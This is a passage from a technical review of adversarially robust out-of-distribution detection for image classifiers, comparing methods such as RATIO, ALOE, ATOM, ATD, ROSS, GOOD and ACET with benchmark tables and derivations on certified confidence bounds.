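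Augustin and colleagues' explanation is that both halves of the objective train the network to keep its output constant throughout a ball, so the outliers act as extra training images for that property. Adversarial training tends to overfit, and its robustness on new images falls late in training, whereas RATIO's robustness peaks at the end. But they chose the stopping point using robust accuracy on the test images, so that late decline can't account for all of RATIO's lead. On SVHN the gain is only 1.8 points, perhaps because web photographs have little in common with digits.

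The CIFAR-10 comparison with ACET is less direct because ACET's network had 18 layers and RATIO's had 50. RATIO trained reliably with 50 layers, so the attacks on task images seem to stabilize training. On SVHN, where both networks had 18 layers, RATIO scores only slightly higher than ACET on attacked outliers (0.975 against 0.960), but its robust accuracy is more than twice as high.

The AUROC under attack also depends heavily on the type of outlier, which the averages don't show. For the CIFAR-10 network with radius 0.25, it is 0.998 on uniform noise and 0.730 on CIFAR-100 photographs. For the CIFAR-100 network, it is 0.289 on CIFAR-10 photographs, well below chance.

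RATIO's raw confidence on task images is also far too low, because half of its training inputs have a uniform target. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.1 percentage points. Dividing the logits by 0.43, which raises confidence, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. This rescaling hardly affects the AUROC, but anyone using a fixed confidence threshold would need to reset it.

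### Why the gradients look more readable

The gradient of a class's confidence with respect to the pixels shows which changes to the image would raise it. In an ordinary network, following the gradient produces fine noise that means nothing to a person, because such noise is enough to raise confidence to nearly 100%. A robust network doesn't respond to small meaningless changes, so raising its confidence takes features of the class itself. When Augustin and colleagues followed the gradients for 500 steps, pointed ears appeared for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer.

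Adversarial training alone gives this effect near task images. When the starting image was an outlier, however, the network became confident before any strong class features were visible. RATIO trains the network to make uniform predictions around outliers, so high confidence should come only after the features appear. On SVHN, adversarial training and RATIO at radius 0.25 had similar robust accuracy, but the images from RATIO contained fewer artefacts. This suggests that robustness on outliers also helps, although Augustin and colleagues judged the images by eye.

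They also noticed that class features emerge at a distance of only 1.0, and they question whether training should enforce robustness beyond that. RATIO's outlier ball has the same radius, so near its edge the uniform target may already penalize confidence in features that are present.

### ALOE and the attack on the filter

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), which has the same objective as RATIO but uses $L_\infty$ balls. The paper's test differs more from RATIO's, because it attacks the filter by moving task images towards a uniform prediction and outliers towards a confident one.

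The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results. All attacks take ten steps and have a radius of 1/255, which is one brightness level. The attacked accuracy comes from a separate attack on the label.

| Training | AUROC, clean | AUROC, both attacked | FPR95, both attacked | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.985 | 0.251 | 1.000 | 94.6 | 28.9 |
| Adversarial, task images only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.984 | 93.0 | 84.8 |
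| Adversarial, with unaltered outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.889 | 93.4 | 78.6 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.540 | 93.9 | 84.0 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the training outliers are attacked. Attacking them cuts FPR95 from 0.889 to 0.540. But a filter that accepts 54% of outliers is still poor, and one brightness level (1/255) is a very small change. At 4/255, ALOE's FPR95 was 0.825. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.920 even at 1/255, and clean accuracy fell from 75.3% with ordinary training to 71.6% with ALOE.

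Chen and colleagues, like Li, Chang and Chen, want altered task images to pass the filter, whereas CCAT is designed to reject them. After an attack of 1/255 on the label, ALOE's filter rejected only 8.9% of the altered images, so the network must label them correctly without relying on the filter to catch its mistakes.

### ATOM and the choice of outliers

The same group's ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, introduced, attacks only the outliers and chooses them more carefully. It uses a reject class instead of a uniform target. Before each epoch, it does the following:

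1. Draw 400,000 candidate outliers and compute the current network's reject probability for each.
2. Sort them so that those the network is most likely to accept come first.
3. Skip the first 50,000 for CIFAR-10, or the first 200,000 for CIFAR-100.
4. Train on the next 100,000, running an adversarial search on half of each batch of outliers.

The skipping is presumably a precaution, since the very hardest candidates probably include pictures of the task's own classes.

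In the group's ablation, the filter was almost useless against $L_\infty$ attacks when trained with mining but without the search. The search worked considerably better with mining than with random outliers. ATOM also worked on corrupted outliers, although it had not been trained on those corruptions. For each test outlier, Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions, using 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and kept the one with the lowest reject probability. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 0.253 for ATOM, 0.563 for OE and 0.669 for ACET. On the harder CIFAR-100, ATOM's FPR95 was 0.932, so this benefit mostly disappeared.

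ATOM does nothing to stop an attacker from getting task images rejected as outliers. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a 100-step attack of size 8/255. On CIFAR-10, attacking the task images reduced ATOM's AUROC from 0.983 to 0.156. Even attacking the outliers, which ATOM is trained to withstand, reduced it to 0.447.

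### A detector that works on features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), separates the filter from the class probabilities. It takes an adversarially trained classifier and removes its last layer. The remaining layers turn an image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$ that changes little when the image changes slightly. A second, small network, the discriminator $D$, uses these features to estimate the probability that the image is in-distribution.

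As in a GAN, a generator $G$ supplies extra outliers from random numbers $\zeta$, but it makes feature vectors, which are much easier to generate than images. Training solves

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(h(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{out}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(h(z+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}\big[\log(1-D(G(\zeta)))\big],$$

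where $\delta$ changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The real outliers are photographs of food. ATD doesn't attack the generated features, because the generator already tries to fool the discriminator.

The table shows AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight outlier sets, under PGD attacks of 8/255 on each detector's own score. The attacks ran for 100 steps on ATD and ATOM and 10 steps on the others. The helper-based variant of adversarial training loses less clean accuracy than the standard one. Its detection score is OpenMax, which recalibrates the logits for unfamiliar inputs.

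| Method | Attack steps | Clean | Task images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, confidence | 10 | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 10 | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| Helper-based variant, OpenMax | 10 | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ALOE, confidence | 10 | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 100 | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
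| ATD | 100 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATD keeps a far higher AUROC than ALOE, even though it was tested against a longer attack. When both in-distribution images and outliers were attacked, AutoAttack lowered ATD's AUROC only slightly, to 0.688. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC with both attacked was 0.553 under PGD, barely above chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more realistic to attack only one of the two at a time, and in that setting ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was about 0.74.

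Most of ATD's robustness seems to come from its features. When both in-distribution images and outliers were attacked, the AUROC was 0.029 with features from an ordinarily trained network. With robust features, it was 0.511 even without attacks in the discriminator's training. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used SVHN to help pick the best discriminator, so ATD relied on some knowledge of outliers beyond its training set.

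They also showed how much an evaluation depends on the attacker's target. OSAD, an earlier defence, adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained network. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.813 when the attack on the task images targeted the label, and 0.544 when it targeted the detector's score.

### Training without outliers

Li, Chang and Chen's 2025 sharpness-aware defence trains without outliers. They consider using outliers impractical because a method like ATD may need a very large collection. Their method trains on attacked images from the classifier's own task so that the features of each class form compact groups, both on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space (a curved space that suits hierarchies). A new image's score is its distance to one of its nearest neighbours among the training features. Before each update, the method also looks for the small weight change that most increases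 the loss, and computes the gradient at the changed weights. This favours weights around which the loss is flat, countering the tendency of adversarial training to make the loss surface rugged.

On CIFAR-10, the reported FPR95 averages 0.277, against 0.426 for ATD, across clean images and five attacks with a radius of 8/255 and ten steps. But these are standard attacks from a software toolbox, normally designed to change the label, and the results suggest that they didn't target the detector. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was slightly higher under PGD (0.881) than on clean images (0.873). For one variant of the method on CIFAR-10, a one-step attack raised the AUROC from 0.603 to 0.952, which an attack designed to fool the detector would be unlikely to do. The defence may well be robust, but these figures aren't comparable with those from attacks on the detector itself.

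### Smoothing the score of a finished network

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each and computes an ordinary detection score, such as confidence, for every copy. Let $m$ be the median score and $d$ the median distance of the scores from $m$. The final score is

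$$\min(s_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - s_{95})\left(1 + \frac{0.05}{d}\right),$$

where 95% of held-out task images have a median above $s_{95}$. The bonus rewards inputs whose score is both high and stable. With $s_{95} = 0.5$ and $m = 0.9$, the final score is 1.9 if $d = 0.02$ but only 1.1 if $d = 0.1$. An input exceeds $s_{95}$ with the bonus exactly when it does so without it. At that threshold, then, the filter's decisions depend only on the median.

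Stoica and colleagues attacked outliers and task images separately, using 40 steps of PGD on the underlying score. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.038 with attacked outliers and 0.279 with attacked task images. ROSS raised these to 0.527 and 0.523, barely better than guessing. At 2/255, ROSS had an AUROC of 0.777 in both cases, so it is more useful against small changes.

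These figures may still be too high, because the attack optimizes the score of the image itself instead of the median over noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS that averages gradients over five noisy copies, at 4/255, but it was weaker than the simple attack by about 3 points of AUROC. A well-run attack on the median should do at least as well as the simple one, so noisy gradients were probably hindering it. Stoica and colleagues accept that adversarially trained defences may still be better against stronger attacks.

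### Where the goals conflict

The noise level in ROSS shows one trade-off unusually clearly. This table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 under the same 40-step attack at 8/255, using GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities.

| Noise level | Clean | Task images attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
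| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

More noise helps against attacks up to a point, but it hides the details that distinguish clean task images from clean outliers. At the highest noise level, so few of these details remain that an attack can do little further damage.

Protecting both sides of a filter can also create a conflict between them, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues show with points in a plane. Attacking the task points during training pushes the filter's boundary away from them, while attacking the outliers pushes it back toward the task points. The conflict is unavoidable only where the perturbation balls around a task point and an outlier overlap, and photographs are rarely similar enough for that, even at a radius of 8/255. In practice, the limit more likely comes from what networks learn than from the images.

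The main trade-off in RATIO's results is between clean and robust accuracy. Doubling the task radius on CIFAR-100 raises robust accuracy from 42.4% to 45.6% but lowers clean accuracy from 74.4% to 69.2%. The AUROC on attacked outliers hardly changes (0.545 to 0.555), so there seems to be little trade-off between robust classification and robust outlier detection. On SVHN, the smaller radius lowers clean accuracy by only about half a point compared with ordinary training.

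Robust detection makes clean outliers harder to detect when they resemble the task's images. On CIFAR-100, OE has an AUROC of 0.919 on clean outliers, compared with 0.869 for RATIO, and OE's clean accuracy is 7 points higher. Under attack, OE's AUROC drops to 0.146 and its accuracy to zero.

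## What is guaranteed near the training outliers?

In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the dataset's classes. An ordinarily trained network was overconfident, while one trained with OE had appropriately low confidence. They then changed the photograph by at most 0.01 per pixel value, which is hardly visible, to maximize the OE network's confidence, and that network became confident too. An ACET network had low confidence on the altered photograph, but this was a mild test because the changes had been optimized against the OE network. For a network trained with their own method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), they proved that no image within 0.01 per pixel value of the photograph gets more than 22.7% confidence in any class.

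Three separate claims can be made about an outlier: the network has low confidence on it, a search found no high-confidence input near it, and a proof shows that no such input exists. The table shows AUROC for each claim, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers. The GOOD network is the version that Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the best compromise for CIFAR-10.

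| Training | Unaltered outliers | After attacks within 0.01 | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

A proved minimum of 0 only means that nobody has proved a higher one. The worst-case AUROC of the ACET network could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.745, while GOOD's must lie between 0.423 and 0.482. ACET may well be the more robust of the two, but we can't tell from these ranges because they overlap.

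### Why a failed search proves little

PGD returns one input from the ball. The highest confidence in the ball is at least the confidence on that input, and could be much higher.

Suppose a ten-class network takes a single number $u$, the ball runs from −0.3 to 0.3, and one class has a logit that exceeds each of the others by $9100\max(0, u-0.299)$. At $u=0.3$ the gap is 9.1 and the confidence is 99.9%. Below 0.299, the prediction is uniform and the gradient is zero, so PGD can't move. It finds the confident input only if it starts in the last 0.001 of the ball, which a random start does with probability 1/600. With 50 random starts, it succeeds about 8% of the time.

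Real networks can be flat for a similar reason. If every ReLU in some layer is off, small changes to the image have no effect on the output. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most outliers for their MNIST networks lay in flat regions, and that a large random first step often moved the search into one. They added searches that started very close to the outlier, at a higher-contrast copy of it, or at images that had worked against other networks. They still warn that their results may overestimate the robustness of some methods.

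ACET's training search has the same weakness, so ACET proves nothing even about the balls it trained on. Even an exact search wouldn't guarantee much about the finished network, because later weight updates could bring back high confidence in a ball that was safe when training searched it. With fresh noise or millions of photographs, training rarely searches the same ball twice.

### A guarantee on average

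If ACET did minimize its objective, a weaker kind of guarantee would follow, which limits how many balls can contain a confident input. For a training outlier $z$, define the excess loss

$$h(z) = \max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\max}(u) + \log K.$$

The lowest possible value of $\ell_{\max}$ is $-\log K$, so $h(z)$ is never negative. $h(z)$ is zero only if the prediction is uniform throughout the ball. If the ball contains an input with confidence $c$, then $h(z)$ is at least $\log(Kc)$.

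Markov's inequality states that if a nonnegative quantity has average $m$, it can reach a value $t$ in at most a share $m/t$ of cases, since a larger share would by itself push the average above $m$. Therefore

$$P\big(\text{the ball contains confidence} \ge c\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[h(z)]}{\log(Kc)}.$$

With ten classes and an average excess of 0.02, at most $0.02/\log 5 \approx 1.2\%$ of balls can contain an input with 50% confidence or more. The limit is 2.9% for 20% confidence and 0.9% for 90% confidence.

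ACET's measured results are roughly consistent with an average excess of 0.02. In the original CIFAR-10 test by Hein and colleagues, about 1 search in 75 seems to have reached full confidence. If all the others stayed at the uniform prediction, the excess would average $\log(10)/75 \approx 0.031$, which means at most 1.9% of searches could reach 50% confidence.

The limit also depends on the form of the loss. The cross-entropy form, which later versions of ACET use, is easier to optimize but gives a weaker guarantee at the same average excess. With this form, an input with 50% confidence can have an excess as low as 0.37, so an average of 0.02 allows up to 5.4% of balls to contain such an input.

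The argument requires the true average of the worst-case loss, which training doesn't provide. The most serious obstacle is that PGD's search is inexact. It can miss the worst input in a ball, so a measured average of 0.02 can only be too low, but Markov's inequality requires an upper bound on the true average. If half of the balls contained a fully confident input that PGD missed, the true average would be at least 1.15, and the limit for 50% confidence would be a useless 72%.

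Training also fits the network to a finite sample of outliers, so an unbiased estimate would need new ones. Even if someone could compute the exact maximum in the ball around each new outlier, it would take about 20,000 balls to be 95% sure, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error), that the true average is no more than 0.02 above the measured one.

Finally, the average covers only one source of outliers. A guarantee for blurred noise doesn't extend to images of classrooms, which blurring noise will almost never produce. *RODEO* (2025) proposes that adversarial training on outliers needs a varied source whose images are close to the in-distribution ones but clearly different in meaning, and uses a diffusion model to make them. A better source would make the average more relevant to real outliers, but the guarantee would still cover only that source.

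Having only a small share of balls that contain a confident input does not help much against an attacker who can choose the starting image. If 1.2% of balls contain such an input and the attacker can find it whenever it exists, the attacker will need to try about 80 random outliers on average.

### Large balls around noise

Meinke and Hein searched much more thoroughly than ACET's original tests did, in balls where their own classifier, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), provably has low confidence. CCU models the in-distribution and outlier densities with 100 Gaussians each and inserts them into the formula for the best prediction.

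A Gaussian's density depends only on the distance to its centre. To bound the confidence in a ball of radius $R$, they can therefore treat every in-distribution centre as $R$ closer to the ball's centre than it is, and every outlier centre as $R$ further away. This gives an upper limit $b$ on the ratio of the two densities anywhere in the ball. With equal weights for the two sources, the confidence is at most

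$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+Kb}{1+b}.$$

They took 200 uniform noise images and found the largest ball around each for which this limit is $1.1/K$, or 11% with ten classes. Solving for $b$ then gives $1/89$, so the modeled outlier density must be at least 89 times the in-distribution density throughout the ball.

These balls are not the cubes that ACET originally used. Meinke and Hein measure distance by

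$$d(x,y) = \big\|C^{-1/2}(x-y)\big\|_2,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training images, with its smallest eigenvalues raised to a millionth of the largest. Changes that are common among the training images count as short under this distance. In photographs, these include a whole region becoming brighter. Fine grain is rare in photographs and counts as long. The balls are therefore ellipsoids, up to 1,000 times longer in one direction than in another. They are large enough that some attacked images look quite unlike the noise they started from, but none of the balls contained a training or test image.

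The attack ran for 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points, increasing the step size after a successful step and halving it after a failed one. The attack succeeded if it found an input with higher confidence than the median in-distribution image. The table compares OE with two versions of ACET on datasets including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing.

| Trained on | Attack wins, OE | Attack wins, ACET, photograph seeds | Attack wins, ACET, noise seeds | AUROC, OE | AUROC, ACET, photograph seeds | AUROC, ACET, noise seeds |
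|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.352 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.357 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 100% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 0.000 | 0.965 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 64.5% | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.359 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0.025 | 0.958 | 0.146 |

OE failed on every noise image for all five datasets, even though its AUROC on unaltered uniform noise was at least 0.976 on each. The photograph-seeded version of ACET failed on only 6 of the 200 noise images for SVHN and 7 for CIFAR-100.

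A success rate of 0% still isn't a proof. Lee and colleagues' GAN-based training, another method in the test, involves no search for confident inputs, yet the attack never succeeded against it on SVHN and always succeeded on CIFAR-10. The SVHN network may have had low confidence throughout those balls, but the result would be the same if the attack had missed confident inputs.

In CCU's own results on CIFAR-10, the AUROC under attack was 1.000, but the proof guarantees only 0.947. This is because the proof shows only that confidence is at most 11% throughout the balls, and 5.3% of real test images get less than that.

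### The shape of the ball

The noise-seeded version of ACET trained on the same kind of image that the attack started from, yet it did far worse on the colour datasets. Meinke and Hein call this counter-intuitive at first sight. They attribute it to the different shapes of the regions searched, since training used L-infinity balls of radius 0.3, which overlap little with the large ellipsoids used in the test.

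In an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3, a pixel value of 0.1 can't rise above 0.4. The search can raise the average brightness of a large patch of uniform noise from about 0.5 to only about 0.755, because values above 0.7 reach the maximum of 1 before rising the full 0.3. The ellipsoid restricts fine grain much more tightly than the ball does but leaves far more room for broad light and dark shapes. An attack within the ellipsoid can probably add shapes with more contrast than ACET's search could reach during training.

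The right seeds clearly weren't enough, but the two versions of ACET also had different seeds, so shape may not explain the whole difference. Training around uniform noise with the ellipsoidal distance would help settle this.

The mismatch also makes it hard to convert CCU's proof into one for L-infinity balls. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to do so by finding an ellipsoid certain to contain each ball. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 0.01, the corners of the ball are about 0.55 from its centre. An ellipsoid that extends 0.55 in its shortest direction could extend 550 in its longest, about ten times the diagonal of the box that holds all valid images. Even around uniform noise, the resulting upper bounds on confidence were above the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image, so they guaranteed nothing. CCU's AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs fell from 0.930 to 0.233 under attacks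 within a radius of 0.01.

### Small balls around real outliers

Most systems are unlikely to receive noise as input, so attacks around real images are a more useful test. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with 500 steps and five restarts. They also used images transferred from attacks on other networks. They trained their ACET networks on attacks that started from photographs and used the same radii as the test. The table gives AUROC.

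| Trained on | Radius | Outliers | OE, unaltered | OE, attacked | ACET, unaltered | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Clothing | 0.999 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Letters | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.959 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | Classrooms | 1.000 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | Blurred noise | 0.970 | 0.080 | 0.999 | 0.835 |
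| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | SVHN | 0.976 | 0.037 | 0.966 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Classrooms | 0.989 | 0.200 | 0.983 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Blurred noise | 0.995 | 0.113 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

On CIFAR-10, a change of a hundredth of the pixel range is enough to defeat OE. The OE house-number classifier is much more robust on photographs, even to a change three times as large, though not on blurred noise, which is smooth like many house numbers. ACET does better than OE in every row, and the attack hardly affects it on most outlier sets. Letters are the main exception, probably because a radius of 0.3 is large enough to make them look more like digits.

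Low confidence sometimes extends past the radius used in training. At a radius of 0.06, twice its training radius, the SVHN network trained with ACET still had an AUROC of at least 0.904 on the three sets of photographs in the main test. But at 0.03, three times its training radius, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC dropped to 0.345 on CIFAR-100 and to just under 0.5 on house numbers and classrooms.

ACET did much worse in a later test. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained it on CIFAR-10 with the original code, an 18-layer network and photographs from OpenImages. Their attack added a gradient-free random search with 5,000 tries per image. It also ran PGD from seven starting points, including a lower-contrast copy of the outlier. Under this attack, at the same radius of 0.01, ACET's AUROC was 0.040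 on CIFAR-100, 0.046 on house numbers and 0.037 on classrooms, little better than OE's. The corresponding values in the 2020 test were 0.745, 0.880 and 0.912.

The stronger attack may not explain the whole difference, because the network, the photographs and the training code had also changed. Meinke and colleagues also found that training with ACET or ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness. Nobody seems to have run the later attack on the 2020 network with these outliers, so the network's 0.745 may or may not hold up. Almost all of the other defences that Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-examined did worse than chance.

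Meinke and colleagues proved that their own network has AUROCs of at least 0.461, 0.533 and 0.583 on the same three outlier sets. These bounds are modest, but they hold against any attack within that radius.

### What a proof requires

The proofs for GOOD and for this later network use interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every unit instead of searching for one bad input. In the example with a single input, $u$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so $u-0.299$ lies between −0.599 and 0.001. The ReLU's output then lies between 0 and 0.001, and the lead is at most 9.1, which reveals the danger that PGD would usually miss. In larger networks the ranges become too wide, because the calculation ignores how units depend on each other. For $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, $\max(0,u-v)+\max(0,v-u)$ never exceeds 1, but interval bounds allow 2. Such errors accumulate over the layers, and for the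 OE and ACET networks the average upper limit on confidence was 100%, which proves nothing. The network must therefore be trained to keep the ranges narrow. GOOD does this by penalizing the largest gap between logits that the ranges allow. On CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues also had to use a fairly shallow network and increase the radius gradually over about 200 epochs, because adding the full penalty at once made the network give uniform predictions for every input. For the version in the first table, they exempted the hardest fifth of the outliers in each batch from the worst-case penalty.

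Other techniques try to prove low confidence for networks that were not trained for it. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact connections between layers with adjustable penalties. Every setting of the penalties gives a valid upper limit on confidence, and an optimizer searches for the lowest limit. For one CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers, this raised the proved AUROC from 0 to 0.29, which is still below chance. A fast exact method for all networks is unlikely because exact verification is NP-hard. According to Meinke and colleagues, the penalty method also gives guarantees for ACET networks, but they are significantly weaker than those from training with interval bounds.

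*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) obtains guarantees for any architecture without extra training. Like ROSS, the method combines the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. Here, a diffusion model cleans the copies first. The guarantee applies to the combined prediction, not to the original network on a single image. It holds in Euclidean balls, so the shape of the ball matters here too. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a guarantee up to a Euclidean distance of 0.25 covers all changes of at most $0.25/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.0045$ per pixel value, less than half the radius in the CIFAR-10 tests above.

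## Does low confidence reach far from all training points?

The proofs of low confidence and the attacks on it all concern balls around particular outliers. Most possible inputs lie outside those balls, so the network's confidence on them depends on how it generalizes. For images, this matters both inside the range of valid pixel values, where real inputs lie, and outside it, where the 2019 theorem applies.

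### How little of the box the balls cover

ACET's balls have a radius of 0.3, which is very large for adversarial training, but each fills at most $0.6^{3072} \approx 10^{-681}$ of the box of valid 32 by 32 colour images. This is the same number that limited the chance of noise landing near a given photograph. A hundred passes through CIFAR-10 search about 5 million balls, which together fill less than $10^{-674}$ of the box. Covering the whole box would take at least $2^{3072}$ balls, or about $10^{925}$, because the box has that many corners and no ball contains two of them.

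Two uniform noise images typically differ by more than 0.3 in about half of their values, so a new noise image will almost never lie in a ball that training has searched. Yet Meinke and Hein's ACET networks perfectly separated new uniform noise from real images on all five datasets (AUROC 1.000), whether the seed images in training were noise or photographs. CCAT similarly generalized from altered training images to noise.

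Since uniform noise samples the box evenly, this AUROC means that nearly all of the box, by volume, gets lower confidence than real images do. But recognizable images of any kind occupy a negligible share of that volume, so the AUROC doesn't show whether confidence is low on unfamiliar ones. After ACET, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.100 on noise but 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs.

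### Multiplying noise until the network is confident

Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on the ACET networks to see what ACET changes outside the box. The factor is again the median scaling needed to reach 99.9% confidence, here over 10,000 noise images. The last two columns give the share of scaled images that still get over 95% confidence after clipping.

| Trained on | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Over 95% after clipping, plain | Over 95% after clipping, ACET |
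|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

A typical colour noise image lies at a Euclidean distance of 32 from the origin, and the diagonal of the box is 55. The plain CIFAR-10 network thus reaches 99.9% confidence at a distance of about 260, and the ACET network at about 1,450, which is 5.6 times as far. If the top class's lead grows roughly in proportion to this distance, dividing the plain network's logits by a temperature of 5.6 would delay 99.9% confidence just as much.

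The CIFAR-100 result is the most informative because the median factor is the same for both networks, so their clipped images are about equally white, with nine in ten values at the maximum. The plain network has over 95% confidence on nearly all of these images, while the ACET network has that much confidence on none. ACET can therefore lower confidence throughout a part of the box that its search never reached and still make no difference further out.

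On SVHN, low confidence doesn't even extend to the whole box. At a factor of 49.8, clipping leaves about 98% of the values at the maximum, and the ACET network has over 95% confidence on half of these nearly white images. Its mean confidence on adversarial noise was only 0.101. ACET's training noise always includes some dark patches, because every noise image is stretched to the full pixel range. The adversarial search can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so almost none of the balls it searches contain a nearly white image.

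### What could a factor of $10^{15}$ mean?

Taken literally, the MNIST figure means the top class's lead grows by about $9.1/(3.0\times10^{15}) \approx 3\times10^{-15}$ per unit of the factor. Trained weights would have to cancel to about 15 digits to produce a slope that small, which is hard to believe.

A more plausible explanation is that a whole layer of ReLUs switches off along most of these rays. The output is then constant, so no scaling factor would give 99.9% confidence. This fits both the 0.0% after clipping and Bitterwolf and colleagues' finding that most outliers for their MNIST networks lay in flat regions.

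The reported number would then be an artefact of the search or of rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around $3\times10^{15}$ are 0.5 apart, so rounding errors in logits of that size could create a lead of 9 by themselves. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is more usual for neural networks, the same would happen at a factor of around $10^7$. Either way, the figure isn't a good measure of how far low confidence extends.

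The test also covers few directions. All the pixel values in a noise image are positive, so its ray is about 30° from the ray towards an all-white image. A network could have low confidence along every such ray and high confidence almost everywhere else.

### Another set of ACET networks

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) ran a similar test. They multiplied 2,000 uniform noise images by a fixed factor of 2,000 and measured the mean confidence of plain, ACET and OE networks on the results.

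| Trained on | Confidence, plain | Confidence, ACET | Confidence, OE | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| SVHN | 0.987 | 0.179 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.042 |

The MNIST and SVHN results are the reverse of those in the 2019 test. In that test, the MNIST network's confidence stayed low up to an extremely large factor, while the SVHN network typically became confident at a factor of about 50. Here the MNIST network is fully confident at a factor of 2,000, while the SVHN network's confidence stays low. Kristiadi and colleagues followed Meinke and Hein's training procedure, so their seed images may have been photographs instead of noise, which could partly explain the reversal.

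The SVHN network's predictions probably aren't uniform in the limit either. If one class leads nine tied ones, a confidence of 0.179 corresponds to a logit lead of 0.67. If that lead grew linearly from zero and reached 0.67 at a factor of 2,000, it would reach 9.1, which gives 99.9% confidence, at a factor of about 27,000.

OE fails on all four datasets, although it's the best of these methods on ordinary photographs. The two tests suggest that confidence outside the box is mostly a by-product of training details. A good result on one dataset doesn't predict the result on another, or even on the same dataset after retraining.

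### A ReLU network that stays unsure

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture can remove the problem. But some ReLU networks are uniform at every large distance, and a small one is easy to build. Take two classes, two inputs, and two points $a$ and $b$ that are well apart, and let

$$f_1(x) = 10\max\big(0,\; 1 - |x_1 - a_1| - |x_2 - a_2|\big),$$

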